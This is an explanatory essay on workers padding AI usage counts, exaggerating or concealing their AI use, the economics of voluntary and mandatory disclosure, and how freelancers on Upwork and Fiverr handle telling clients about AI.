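When a branch switched to the lower target, its employees submitted 29 fewer queries a month on average, or about 30% fewer. The drop was much smaller than 100 because many employees had never come near the old target. About 26 of the 29 were repeated or off-task queries. Other queries fell by about 3, which could be due to chance, and the number with the highest score for relevance to the employee's work rose by 11 or 12.

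Sales rose too. The researchers had individual results for just over 500 salespeople, whose monthly sales went up by 7% after the switch. The branches decided for themselves when to switch, but those that switched resembled the others beforehand, and their sales hadn't been growing faster. This makes it less likely that sales rose only because better-run branches switched first.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The salespeople worked in only eight branches, and the margin of error puts the gain between about 1% and 13%. Even at two minutes each, cutting 26 pointless queries saves less than an hour a month, which doesn't seem enough to raise sales by 7%. Gong and colleagues suggest that the end-of-month rush may have taken time from sales work at a bad time, or that salespeople may have got more from the queries they still made, but they can't separate the two explanations.

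### Why counting AI use invites padding

The company wanted its employees to use AI where it helped, but it could easily count only how often they used it. Suppose an employee has 120 questions a month that the assistant can usefully answer. If the target is 200, the employee can make up another 80 or risk a warning and a fine, but if it is 100, the employee has no reason to make up any. A colleague with only 60 useful questions would still have to make up 40 to reach the lower target, which may be why padding shrank at that target without disappearing.

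A query count is also a poor signal of ability. Submitting a pointless query takes a skilled user about as long as an unskilled one, so both can reach 200 equally easily. The skilled user may even have to pad the count more, because they can get a good sales pitch from one careful request when someone else needs six attempts. A manager who judged skill by the count would have learned little about the employees who stopped at exactly 200, and would have thought AI adoption was failing in the branches that switched while their sales were rising.

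The company could have graded the queries as the researchers did and counted only the relevant ones. That might work until employees learned about the grading. They could then make up questions that sounded like work, or have a chatbot write them. Output measures, such as sales, are harder to game this way, but they don't show how much of the output is due to AI.

Padding happens at more than one company. People in the technology industry call it "tokenmaxxing", after tokens, the small chunks of text in which AI companies measure use. There is less evidence that firms are trying to stop it. The newsletter HR Insights Today reported in April 2026 that some organizations were starting to judge AI by output and impact instead of raw usage, but this was a brief summary of another outlet's article and doesn't show how common the change is. The medical-device company reduced padding, but only because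 its employees had complained about the time it took.

### How many workers admit to exaggerating

Most figures on exaggeration come from companies with something to sell to employers. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 48% of 1,000 American workers surveyed by Visier, a workforce analytics firm, admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders. According to Visier's Andrea Derler, workers were more likely to do so if their employer required AI use or if they felt that managers were judging them on it. That fits what happened at the medical-device company, although workers at firms with mandates may differ in other ways.

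*Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey of 2,037 American workers by WalkMe, which sells AI software to large companies. The share who said they had pretended to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45% in 2025 to 28% in 2026. CIO Dive reports that about a third said they had pretended to be more skilled with AI than they were. The figure was 45% among Gen Z workers and 13% among baby boomers. Among Gen Z workers, 31% said that overstating their skills had caused a real problem, such as a missed deadline or a bad decision.

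WalkMe thinks that some workers who used to pretend to be good with AI now sincerely overrate themselves. In its survey, 90% felt confident using AI, but only about 25% said it worked on the first try, and half had spent longer getting AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, since even skilled users often need several attempts. But if WalkMe is right, penalizing lies wouldn't help employers much, because these workers believe what they claim.

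The highest figure comes from GCheck, which sells background checks and so benefits if employers distrust applicants. In its April 2026 survey of 1,500 American full-time employees, nearly two thirds admitted exaggerating their AI skills, according to TechRadar's *It's not just you*, and only 34% thought they could confidently do everything they claimed. But much of the exaggeration was mild. The most common form, at 40%, was speaking confidently about AI in meetings to avoid seeming behind, while 16% said they had directly lied about their experience. About three quarters said they were overstating skills they meant to learn eventually.

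Most of GCheck's respondents had little reason to fear being caught exaggerating. Their employers had never tested the AI skills of 64% of them, and only 39% believed their employer could verify them effectively. Twenty-nine percent said they would be more honest if employers made clear what they would check. This suggests that employers could cheaply get more accurate claims by doing so, if people would act as they said in the survey.

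Results from other surveys vary widely. *Nearly 1 in 3 Canadians admit to exaggerating AI skills at work* (Wilson, 2026) reports TD Bank's figure. *A sixth of US workers pretend to use AI* (Macao News) covers a survey of 1,047 American professionals by the hiring platform Howdy. About a sixth said they sometimes pretend to use AI, and three quarters said their employer expected them to use it. The lower share isn't surprising, because pretending to use AI at all is a bigger lie than exaggerating a little.

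Differences in the surveys' wording probably explain much of the range from a sixth to nearly two thirds. The surveys count people who admit to exaggerating but don't compare anyone's claims with their abilities, so an employer can't use them to decide how far to discount a typical claim.

### Claiming the skill and hiding the help

Many workers also hide their AI use. Use.AI, an AI company, surveyed 9,684 workers and found that 39% had submitted AI-assisted work without saying so and 30% had accepted praise for work that AI had largely produced (Euronews, *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are*, 2026). In the same survey, 19% said AI-assisted work had contributed to a promotion.

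Some workers both exaggerate and play down their AI use, depending on the audience. Fortune (2025) reported that 28% of Gen Z workers exaggerated it to some people and 14% played it down to others.

An AI skill claim and a disclosure of AI use affect an employer's judgment differently. A designer can write "experienced with image generators" on a résumé without explicitly diminishing the posters in the portfolio. But the label "made with AI assistance" under a poster makes that poster weaker evidence of the designer's unaided ability, and it does little to prove skill with AI.

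When employers measure AI use by counting queries, an employee can similarly get credit for using AI while keeping full credit for the work it helped with. The employee can show a manager 200 queries a month without saying which reports AI helped to write.

Separate experiments support each half of this explanation. Recruiters favored applicants who listed AI skills. In Atlassian's experiment, office workers were less likely to recommend a colleague who admitted using AI for an email. Some of this difference may come from the setting rather than from whether someone claimed AI skill or admitted AI use, because the recruiters were comparing strangers for a job while the office workers were judging one colleague's finished work.

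Who is judging may also matter. Recruiters who used AI every day or week chose software engineers with AI skills about 75% of the time, while those who used it monthly or less barely favored applicants with AI skills. Similarly, when engineers reviewed identical code, the ones who marked down use of the AI assistant were those who hadn't adopted it. So the people who reward AI skill claims may not be the same people who penalize disclosure. If so, a worker would benefit from talking up AI to a manager who uses it and keeping quiet in front of one who doesn't. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Atlassian found a large penalty even though nearly all office workers use AI.

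No study has yet tested how the same recruiters judge applicants who list AI skills, applicants who label a portfolio piece as AI-assisted, and applicants who do both. Such an experiment could show whether the two statements affect each other. A recruiter who reads "experienced with image generators" on a designer's résumé has good reason to suspect that the unlabelled posters in the portfolio were made with one. If recruiters make that connection, the designer already incurs part of the disclosure penalty by claiming the skill. If they don't, the designer gets credit both for being good with AI and for having made the posters without it.

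## When workers gain by disclosing and when by staying silent

Whether a worker gains by disclosing AI use depends largely on what clients assume when the worker says nothing. They don't necessarily assume that the work was done without AI. Economists have studied the choice to disclose since around 1980, usually in markets where sellers know how good a product is and buyers don't. In their best-known result, sellers reveal everything even when no law requires it. Workers who use AI don't reveal everything, and the reasons the result fails help explain what they do instead.

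### Why silence can count against a worker

Suppose three equally common kinds of freelancer take on the same sort of job. One does 90% of the work personally and leaves the rest to AI, another does 50%, and the third does 10%. (Percentages are a crude measure of contribution, but they keep the arithmetic simple.) The client wants people who can do the work without AI, and would pay them $90, $50 and $10 respectively if it knew their shares. Each freelancer can either prove their share at no cost, for instance by showing a log that nobody can alter, or say nothing.

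If all the freelancers stay silent, the client pays everyone the average, $50. The 90% freelancers can get $90 by showing their logs, so they do. The client now knows that the silent freelancers did 50% or 10% of the work, and pays them $30. The 50% freelancers can then get more by showing their logs, so they do too. This process, called unraveling, leaves only the 10% freelancers silent, and the client pays $10 to anyone without a log.

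Two economists published versions of the argument in 1981. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with boxes of apples. If the label promises "at least six apples", a sensible buyer expects exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. In the same way, a client should read "I wrote at least half of this report" as "I wrote half". Buyers can work this out without any experience with the seller by asking who would benefit from such a vague statement.

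In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman can withhold facts but can't state false ones, and the buyer assumes anything withheld is very unfavorable. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman picks the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. A client who has time to read only three entries from a freelancer's log should therefore expect the freelancer to pick the three most flattering.

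Grossman concluded that if buyers can check claims for free, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. On this reasoning, a client wouldn't need to ask about AI.

### What stops the unraveling

In their review *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), Dranove and Jin ask why sellers don't disclose as the argument predicts. For AI use, the most obvious reason is that clients can't check most claims. Without logs, a 10% freelancer can say "90%" as easily as anyone else, so the client learns nothing from the claim and goes back to paying everyone $50.

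Grossman proposes warranties for claims that nobody can check. A freelancer who can't prove how they did an analysis can still promise to refund the fee if the analysis turns out to be wrong. With a full warranty, the buyer no longer needs to know the seller's quality. This suits a client who wants one sound report, but the warranty covers the result however the freelancer produced it, so it mostly reflects the freelancer's ability with AI. A full warranty on an employee is also hard to imagine, because an employer can't recover two years spent training the wrong person.

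Another obstacle is that proof usually costs money or time. Suppose a freelancer spends $25 worth of time preparing a log, mostly to remove other clients' private data. The 90% freelancers still show theirs, because they net $65. The 50% freelancers would net only $25, less than the $30 they get by staying silent, so unraveling stops after one step. The three kinds used to earn $50 each and now earn $65, $30 and $30, which is $25 less in total because of the time spent preparing the log.

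Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that sellers left to themselves disclose more than is good for society, and that the government should subsidize sales made without disclosure instead of requiring disclosure. The example shows part of the reason, since the log moves money from some freelancers to others and uses some up in the process. A log could also help the client choose the right person for the next job, which would make it worth paying for. Jovanovic found too much disclosure even when information has this kind of wider value, but warned that the result may depend on assuming that sellers can't misrepresent anything.

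*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) describes a third obstacle, using company managers who may or may not have news to report. If investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, managers with bad news can hide among those with none. Freelancers are in a similar position when some have logs and others worked in an ordinary word processor. Suppose logs are free to show, but only half the freelancers of each type have one. The 90% and 50% freelancers who have logs show them. The silent group consists of everyone without a log, who did 50% of the work on average, and the 10% freelancers who hide their logs. This group's average is 40%, so silence earns $40. A 10% freelancer who hides a log therefore earns four times what showing it would bring, while a 90% freelancer without a log earns $50 less than they would with one.

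Economists face this choice when they decide whether to disclose AI use in a working paper. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, examined 24 working paper series and found that about one paper in five disclosed AI use by the second half of 2026. Of the papers written since 2022 that software flagged for AI-like prose, only about one in eight disclosed any AI use. Some of the rest may only read like AI, and the software flagged only about one in seven of the papers that did disclose. Readers therefore can't tell much from the lack of a disclosure.

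Most of the disclosures were about coding, data work or analysis rather than writing alone. Papers that disclosed AI use credited about half an assistant more, on average, than the same economist's other papers. Fourie's preferred explanation is that cheaper coding and data work lead economists to take on bigger projects, which need more help. But teams that keep fuller records might report both AI and human help more often. That would fit Dye's theory, since disclosure would depend partly on whether a team had kept anything to disclose.

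Finally, clients may not be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which one player held information and the other had to guess it. Informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. But without repeated feedback, many guessers underestimated how bad the withheld news was. Employers rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out which silent applicants used AI.

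### The price of hiding AI use

In a second example, a client values a piece of work at $100 when they believe the worker didn't use AI. Admitting AI use costs the worker $15, a smaller cut than in most of the pay experiments. If the client discovers hidden AI use, the worker loses $60.

A client who assumes that work with no AI disclosure was done without AI pays $100 for it. A worker who used AI gets $85 by disclosing it. A worker who hides it gets $100, but loses $60 of that if discovered. Hiding therefore earns more on average when the chance of discovery is below 15/60, or 25%.

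A better-informed client knows that 80 of every 100 workers use AI and that none of them admit it. The client therefore pays every worker $88, the average value of work from 20 people whose work is worth $100 and 80 whose work is worth $85. A worker who hides AI use now earns only $3 more than one who admits it, and hiding earns less on average than admitting once the chance of discovery exceeds 3/60, or 5%.

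The 20 people who didn't use AI lose $12 each, because they also get $88 instead of $100. Together they lose $240, the same amount the 80 users gain at $3 each. Non-users therefore have the strongest reason to want disclosure. If proving they didn't use AI cost less than $12, they would do it. Anyone who stayed silent would then get only $85, and users would gain nothing by hiding their AI use.

When the chance of discovery is between 5% and 25%, some users hide and some admit. If all of them admitted, silence would be worth $100 again and hiding would pay. If all of them hid, silence would be worth too little to justify the risk. The numbers settle where a user does equally well either way:

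| Chance of discovery | Users who hide, out of 80 | What silence pays | Non-user's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | $88 | $12 |
| 10% | 30 | $91 | $9 |
| 15% | 13 | $94 | $6 |
| 20% | 5 | $97 | $3 |
| 25% | 0 | $100 | $0 |

A 10% chance of discovery makes 50 of the 80 users disclose if clients are suspicious of silence, but makes none disclose if clients take silence at face value. Suspicion and detection together therefore lead to much more disclosure than either does alone.

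The example assumes that discovery doesn't change the makeup of the silent group. If clients caught some workers hiding AI use before paying them, the remaining silent workers would include slightly fewer AI users. Clients would then pay silent workers a little more, and the 5% limit would rise to about 5.2%.

Detection can also discourage workers from proving they didn't use AI. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that the threat of shareholder lawsuits for hiding bad news leads companies to disclose less good news. In the example, suppose a non-user can prove for $10 that they didn't use AI. If hidden AI use has a 5% chance of discovery, proof saves the non-user $12 and is worth paying for. At 10%, it would save only $9, so they stay silent and rely on the fear of discovery to deter most users from staying silent too.

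The chance that hidden AI use will be discovered depends on who sees the work. According to *The Fabricated Front* (2026), workers who hide AI use from managers are often open about it with colleagues, who can recognize it more easily. Consultants on fixed-price contracts, for instance, hide the time they save from clients but share their methods with other consultants. They may also be more open with colleagues because colleagues usually can't cut their fees.

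When a team discloses AI use without saying who used it, each member may bear only part of the $15 cost. Fourie therefore expected papers with more authors to disclose more often. Papers that disclosed AI use had slightly more authors than other papers by the same economist, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

### When workers falsely claim to use AI

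Some clients prefer AI use, for example because they want a worker who can produce the next report just as quickly. Suppose work is still worth $100 without AI but $115 with it. Workers who used AI now disclose it willingly, while those who didn't are tempted to claim they did. If clients believe every claim, a false one earns the worker an extra $15 and is profitable as long as the chance of discovery is below 25%, the same threshold as for hiding AI use.

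Client suspicion affects the two cases differently. If all 100 workers claim to use AI and 80 really do, the claim is worth $112. A non-user still gains $12 by lying, and the lie is profitable until the chance of discovery reaches 20%. When most of the silent workers were hiding AI use, suspicion cut the limit from 25% to 5%. It has much less effect here because most of the claims are true.

False claims of AI use are also harder to punish because workers can easily make them true. Someone who wrote a report alone can paste it into a chatbot, ask for suggestions and ignore them. The employees who padded their query counts at the medical-device company did much the same thing. A worker who falsely claims not to have used AI can make the claim true only by redoing the work without it.

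### A platform that requires disclosure

Workers can also choose not to use AI, an option the example leaves out. If AI saves a worker only $10 of effort, and hiding it is too risky, they do better to work unaided and earn $100 than to admit AI use and earn $85. Almog found a similar response in an experiment, where workers switched to the AI's recommendation in 30.5% of cases normally, but in 26.2% when evaluators could see how much they relied on it. Relying less on the AI hurt their performance.

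Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model all three choices. In their model, a platform such as YouTube takes a cut *r* of creators' revenue. A creator makes one item. Without AI, the item has quality 1 and costs *c* to make. With AI, it has quality *v*, which may be higher or lower than 1, and costs a fraction *δ* of *c*.

Viewers who learn that AI made an item value it at a fraction *f* of its quality. This fraction is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across creators, so some have audiences that hardly mind AI and others have audiences that place almost no value on AI-made items. The platform detects undisclosed AI with probability *β*. A creator who is caught faces a penalty *p*, and viewers reduce the item's value by a further factor *k* because the creator hid the use of AI.

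| Choice | Creator's profit |
|---|---|
| Don't use AI | (1 − *r*) − *c* |
| Use AI and disclose it | (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc* |
| Use AI and conceal it | (1 − *r*)[(1 − *β*)*v* + *β*(*fkv* − *p*)] − *δc* |

Creators with tolerant audiences disclose, since they have little to lose. Those with the most hostile audiences avoid AI while human work is still competitive, because they would lose the most if caught. Creators in between are drawn to using AI and concealing it. The platform accounts for these reactions when it sets the penalty that brings in the most revenue.

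To illustrate their results, Wu and colleagues assume a 60% chance of detection, a 30% commission, a production cost of 0.5, and a further 20% loss of value for creators who get caught. If AI also halves the cost of production, their formulas give the following results:

| Quality of AI work (human work = 1) | Platform's best penalty | Don't use AI | Conceal AI | Disclose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
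| 1.0 | 0.11 | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0% | 77% | 23% |

When AI is only as good as a person, a small penalty deters all concealment, and everyone who uses AI discloses it. At a quality of 1.5, concealment is so profitable that stopping it completely would take a penalty of 0.44. That would also drive away good AI content, so the platform sets the penalty at 0.31 and tolerates some concealment. At 2.0, everyone uses AI and penalties would only make valuable content worth less, so the platform drops them, and most creators conceal their AI use.

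Instead of requiring disclosure, the platform can rely on its own detector, which labels the AI work it finds without penalizing anyone. It would require disclosure only in the first of the table's three cases, where the requirement raises its revenue by about 5%, cuts creators' total profit by about 11%, and reduces the share of creators who use AI from 60% to 36%. Wu and colleagues show more generally that requiring disclosure benefits the platform only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate, and that it always lowers creators' total profit. It also lowers overall content quality whenever it discourages the use of AI that is better than human work.

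### From online content to hiring

The creators' losses in the model depend on the assumption that viewers draw no conclusion from a missing label. If the platform doesn't detect AI in a video, viewers value it at its full quality, however many other creators are hiding AI. This assumption is reasonable for viewers who just want to be entertained, but less so for employers, who use a portfolio to predict what an applicant will do next and have good reason to wonder about unlabelled work.

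No creator in the model gains from a disclosure rule, because those who work without AI already get full value for doing so. But in hiring, applicants who worked unaided can gain a great deal. In the earlier example, an effective rule would give each of them back $12 and cost each AI user $3. If AI use stayed the same, workers as a group would neither gain nor lose.

An employer can usually do no more than reject an applicant caught hiding AI use, while a platform can demote a creator's next 50 uploads. Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of getting a job if the employer thinks they wrote the application alone, and a 5% chance if they admit using AI. If the only penalty is rejection, they do better by hiding it as long as the chance of discovery is below 50%. Applicants with almost no chance of the job have almost nothing to lose by lying, so the threat of rejection does least to deter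 some of the people an employer most needs to screen out. A freelancer with years of reviews on one platform has much more to lose.

The model also assumes that the platform corrects false accusations at no cost after an appeal, but rejected applicants rarely learn the reason, let alone get to appeal. If an employer's checks wrongly flag one unaided applicant in 20, and each flagged applicant loses $60, unaided applicants lose $3 on average. That is as much as AI users gained by hiding their AI use when nobody checked.

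The platform's reason for dropping penalties doesn't apply to every employer. The platform earns more when content is better, whether a person or AI made it, and a client who only wants a good report could reason the same way. But some employers need workers who can do the job without AI. As AI improves, these employers can infer less about that ability from finished work, so they have more reason to ask applicants how they produced it.

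### Voluntary rules, mandates and audits

A disclosure rule makes hiding AI use more serious because silence then breaks the rule. Without the rule, a worker found to have used AI might lose only $20, and clients would need to discover 75% of hidden use to stop all hiding. If the rule raises that loss to $60, discovering 25% is enough. But the rule doesn't help clients discover hidden use, so without checks it relies mainly on workers' honesty.

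The earlier example of 80 AI users and 20 non-users shows what each group would earn under different rules:

| Rule | Each AI user gets | Each non-user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, with no way to prove anything | $88 | $88 |
| Voluntary, where non-users can prove it for $5 | $85 | $95 |
| Mandatory without checks, where half of the users obey | $85 if they obey, $90 if they don't | $90 |
| Mandatory, with audits that catch at least 25% of hidden use | $85 | $100 |

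The unchecked mandate is the least fair of these rules. Honest users lose $3 compared with the first rule, and those who break the mandate gain $2, because each honest disclosure makes silence look a little more trustworthy. Honest users might reasonably stop disclosing once they notice this.

Non-users do best under audits. Audits need not be very expensive, because once users disclose, only the 20 silent pieces need checking. If a check always finds hidden AI, checking five of those pieces is enough to reach a 25% chance of detection. If it finds hidden AI only half the time, the client has to check ten. Somebody has to pay for the checks, however, and they have to continue even though they rarely catch anyone, because hiding AI use becomes profitable again if the client stops.

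Clients pay $88 on average in every row, so they gain from disclosure only if they can use the information. An employer who needs workers who are able without AI can identify the 20 non-users under the second and fourth rules, but not under the first. If the job will involve AI, or if the $15 deduction reflects stigma rather than a real difference in ability, accurate labels may lead the employer to make worse choices.

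Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, found signs of this problem at a large consulting firm. Two master's students, acting as junior analysts, wrote research briefs for four imaginary clients without AI, then revised them using ChatGPT. Managers at the firm judged the briefs in separate rooms, and only those in one room learned how the analysts had produced each brief. Disclosure left managers better informed about the use of ChatGPT. But it didn't significantly reduce the overall costs that arise when managers and analysts have different information and interests, because managers undervalued the analysts' contribution to the AI-assisted briefs. Those briefs had taken more human work than the versions without AI, since the analysts had written a full version before using ChatGPT.

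Evidence from other markets gives some support for mandates. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and sent customers to the cleaner ones. When nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier food tended to disclose and others often didn't, so mandatory labels also revealed which foods were less healthy. Public report cards in health care changed how providers behaved, but also led some to select their patients. Workers could similarly respond to an AI disclosure rule by choosing tools or tasks just outside its definition of AI use.

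Inspectors can visit a kitchen and laboratories can measure the sugar in a cereal, but clients often can't find out who wrote a paragraph last month. A duty to keep records may therefore achieve more than a duty to disclose. Among the three kinds of freelancer, those who did 10% of the work earned $40 by staying silent because half of all freelancers had no log. If everyone had to keep one, clients could again treat a missing log as bad news, and all the freelancers who did 90% of the work could prove it.

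## Disclosure negotiated with clients on freelance platforms

Freelancers rarely face a general duty to disclose AI use, or audits to enforce one. They have no staff handbook to consult, and a job may last only days, so they and their clients either agree on what to disclose or leave the question open.

### What Upwork and Fiverr require

In March 2023, a freelancer asked on Upwork's community forum where the platform stood on ChatGPT, starting an argument that lasted nearly a year (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Upwork changed its terms a month after the question. Under the terms described in its *Trust and Safety AI Update* (2023), freelancers may use any tools, including generative AI, unless the client expressly restricts them. Using AI to "substantially bolster" a proposal or a piece of work counts as misrepresentation if the client has restricted it, or if it violates someone else's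 rights. Upwork recommended that freelancers and clients discuss their tools, but didn't require it. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, the 2026 paper that recounts the forum argument, is therefore not quite right that Upwork still had no formal guideline on AI when the paper was being written in 2025.

Upwork has since added to these rules with terms that took effect in September 2025. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for working conditions, summarizes them in *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* (2025). Workers must not pass off AI-generated content as their own original work, particularly if the contract prohibits AI. The word "particularly" leaves it unclear how the rule applies when the client has said nothing about AI.

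On June 30, 2026, Upwork introduced a stricter rule for a small trial that lets people connect their own AI agents to the platform. According to the *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, a connected agent can search for jobs by itself and draft proposals for the user to confirm, but it can't sign contracts or move money. Any proposal, message, job post or invitation the agent drafts must carry a label saying so, and the user must not remove or hide the label.

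Whether a proposal gets this label depends on how the text reached Upwork. If a freelancer has ChatGPT write a letter and pastes it into the form, the letter goes out unlabeled because no connected agent submitted it. Clients therefore can't assume that unlabeled proposals were written without AI, and freelancers who fear a disclosure penalty can easily avoid the label.

Fiverr allows AI in every category of work, as long as freelancers put in their own effort and adapt the result to the client. It warns clients that freelancers may not disclose all their tools, so a client who wants no AI should say so before ordering or right after. A freelancer who gets such a request has to explain how they plan to work and respect the client's wishes. Fiverr's *Community Standards* also forbid selling the same AI-generated work to several clients.

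When a client and a freelancer disagree about AI use, Fiverr considers whether the client stated a preference in time, whether the work is accurate and tailored, and whether it reflects the freelancer's own effort. Deceiving a client about AI use can lead to a full refund and a permanent ban.

| Work record | Upwork | Fiverr |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal or offer | AI allowed unless the client restricts it; label required if a connected agent wrote it | AI allowed; freelancer must explain the planned workflow if the client asks for work without AI |
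| Profile and portfolio | General duty to represent experience and skills accurately | No separate rule in the AI guidelines |
| Deliverable | AI allowed unless the client restricts it; no passing off AI content as original work | AI allowed if the freelancer tailors the work; no AI if the client asked for none |

Clients are especially exposed to undisclosed AI use in portfolios, which they see before there is an order or contract in which they could restrict it. Upwork requires freelancers to represent their skills accurately, and a designer who presents generated posters as proof of drawing ability arguably breaks that rule. It is less clear whether a designer breaks it by displaying the posters without explaining how they were made.

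Both platforms leave it to the client to raise the subject of AI use in finished work. A freelancer who doesn't mention AI is usually within the rules, so the client can conclude very little from the silence.

### How freelancers handle the question

Hwang and colleagues studied what freelancers do under these conditions. They first held 45-minute interviews with 41 people whom they had recruited through Upwork, Fiverr, Freelancer.com, PeoplePerHour and Toptal. They sorted the answers into five practices:

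| Practice | Freelancers | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Passive disclosure | 16 (39%) | Tell the client only when asked |
| Framed disclosure | 9 (22%) | Mention AI, but stress that it only helped and that they made the decisions |
| Situational disclosure | 8 (20%) | Decide by project, for instance disclosing on sensitive work but not on transcription |
| Proactive disclosure | 5 (12%) | Mention AI in the proposal, the contract or a note with the finished work |
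| Non-disclosure | 3 (7%) | Never tell the client |

Most freelancers who kept quiet did so because they thought AI was so common that mentioning it would be odd, not because they feared how clients would react. One compared it to discussing with your boss which program you use for email. When clients did ask, passive disclosers tended to answer in general terms, such as "I used AI to draft ideas", which disclosed AI use but hardly attributed the work. Framed disclosure comes closer to attribution because freelancers distinguish their part from the AI's, though they choose the framing to reassure the client.

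The researchers surveyed 100 more freelancers and 145 clients. Among the clients, 25.9% expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 8.6% of the freelancers said they would. Another 53.8% of the freelancers and 40.7% of the clients considered disclosure unnecessary. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups answered slightly different questions, since freelancers reported what they would do and clients reported what freelancers should do. Many clients didn't mind either way, so a freelancer who doesn't disclose AI use will disappoint perhaps one client in four.

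Passive disclosure was the most common practice in the interviews but not in the survey, where its share was at most 38% because the other two answers account for the rest. Interviewees may have been less willing to say on a video call that they would never disclose, or the survey's three options may have been too crude for people whose answer was "it depends".

About 81% of clients encouraged some use of AI, and 39% wanted freelancers to use it as much as possible. Only 14% discouraged it entirely. But clients who discussed AI before signing a contract usually conveyed only a general attitude, so freelancers looked for hints in the job itself. One said that a client who wants 500 spreadsheet tasks done by next Wednesday is clearly allowing AI.

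Freelancers rated clients' ability to detect AI use higher than clients did. Nearly two thirds of the freelancers believed that clients could spot AI use about 75% of the time just by looking at the work. Clients rated their own ability at 3.11 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "sometimes," or about half the time. Even clients may have overestimated their ability, since the recruiters who had to guess which Dutch students' cover letters ChatGPT had helped with did no better than chance.

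This difference explains how both sides can feel they have behaved reasonably. A freelancer who thinks the client can tell that AI was used takes the lack of a complaint as approval, which one interviewee called a "silent 'yes'". The client may not have noticed the AI use, and may take the freelancer's silence to mean there was nothing to report.

It also sets these freelancers apart from those in the earlier example, who hid AI use because discovery was unlikely. In that example discovery cost $60 and admission cost $15, so someone who expected discovery three times in four would lose $45 on average by hiding, and should admit it. But if only one in seven clients who find out objects, the average loss falls to about $6. Clients who believe they don't mind AI use may still penalize those who admit it, as the Macquarie experiment suggested. Keeping quiet then makes sense even for people who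 expect clients to notice. One interviewee reasoned this way, saying it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission" because the benefits of AI so clearly outweighed the risks.

None of the interviewees reported an open conflict with a client over AI. They assumed that an angry client could end the contract or demand a refund, and that the platform would probably take the client's side. But one said that losing the pay for a job doesn't matter much once you have the next contract. A salaried employee who loses a manager's trust can't recover as quickly.

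Whether a client learns about AI use depends largely on whether the freelancer happens to mention it. Asking every applicant the same question would leave much less to chance. Of the 41 interviewees, 38 said they would disclose in at least some circumstances, and most of those would do so whenever asked. Applicants might answer less honestly when a job depends on it, and the researchers found that the platforms give clients no tool for checking. Asking in advance would still help clients on Fiverr, where a preference stated only after delivery counts for less in a dispute.

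### Why written policies don't settle it

Several freelancers told Hwang and colleagues that they would happily follow rules about AI if clients gave them any. The researchers tested whether freelancers could tell what clients' policies allowed. Each client in the survey supplied a policy, or wrote one if they had none, and chose which of five levels of AI use it was meant to allow. Another 100 freelancers then read five policies each, one from each level, and chose the level they thought the client had meant.

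The table below shows how far the average answer was from the client's intention. A positive number means that freelancers thought the policy allowed more AI than it did. The last column shows what the average error would be if freelancers had picked levels at random.

| What the client meant to allow | Freelancers' average error, in levels | Average error from random picking |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | +0.3 | +2 |
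| AI for minor tasks | +0.8 | +1 |
| AI for major tasks | −0.1 | 0 |
| AI as much as possible | −0.5 | −1 |
| Full automation | −1.4 | −2 |

Freelancers read strict policies as looser than they were and loose policies as stricter. The scale partly explains this pattern, because a reader can't mistake a ban for anything stricter, or full automation for anything looser. Careless reading alone would produce errors in both directions. Comparing freelancers' answers with random picks is more informative, and it shows that they did far better than chance on bans but not much better on "minor tasks" or full automation.

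Answers for "major tasks" varied widely, but the mistakes in each direction roughly canceled out, so the tiny error doesn't mean that people understood those policies. When freelancers judged specific uses of AI, such as drafting an email, they did worst under the two middle policies.

The main problem is that freelancers and clients disagree about which tasks are minor. Everyone considered proofreading minor. Freelancers also considered emails minor, but clients thought an email to a customer was major. All the clients considered coming up with ideas major, while many freelancers thought early brainstorming was minor. Freelancers considered data analysis minor unless the data were sensitive. Clients thought it depended on the job and that it was obviously major for a data scientist.

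A vague disclosure can mislead a client. Suppose a copywriter gets the idea for a campaign from an AI, writes every word alone and tells the client that AI helped with "minor tasks". The copywriter is being honest, but the client may have been paying mainly for the idea. A statement that names the tasks avoids this problem. Hwang and colleagues, two of whom work at IBM, recommend IBM's attribution toolkit partly for this reason.

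Clients' unclear wording added to the confusion. Some "no AI" policies permitted AI for administrative work or first drafts. Other clients told freelancers to use AI "with common sense", or not to let it make final decisions, without saying which decisions counted as final. Freelancers who had already worked under a written policy were better at interpreting new ones, so some of the confusion may fade with practice.

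Bans also discourage disclosure. Under policies that allowed AI for some tasks, about half of the freelancers thought they should volunteer what they had used it for, although most clients with such policies didn't think it necessary. Under bans, clients wanted to know about any AI use, but freelancers often saw no reason to report it because doing so would only prove they had broken the rule.

Some freelancers don't disclose AI use because they obeyed a ban and have nothing to disclose. On the whole, freelancers planned to follow the policies as they understood them. But they read bans as slightly looser than clients intended, so a few will use AI in good faith and find out later that it wasn't allowed. If they admit it then, they could lose the fee, whereas under a permissive policy they would lose a little credit at most. A client who bans AI because the job requires ability without it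 most needs to hear from the freelancers who used it, but they will therefore be the least likely to tell the client.

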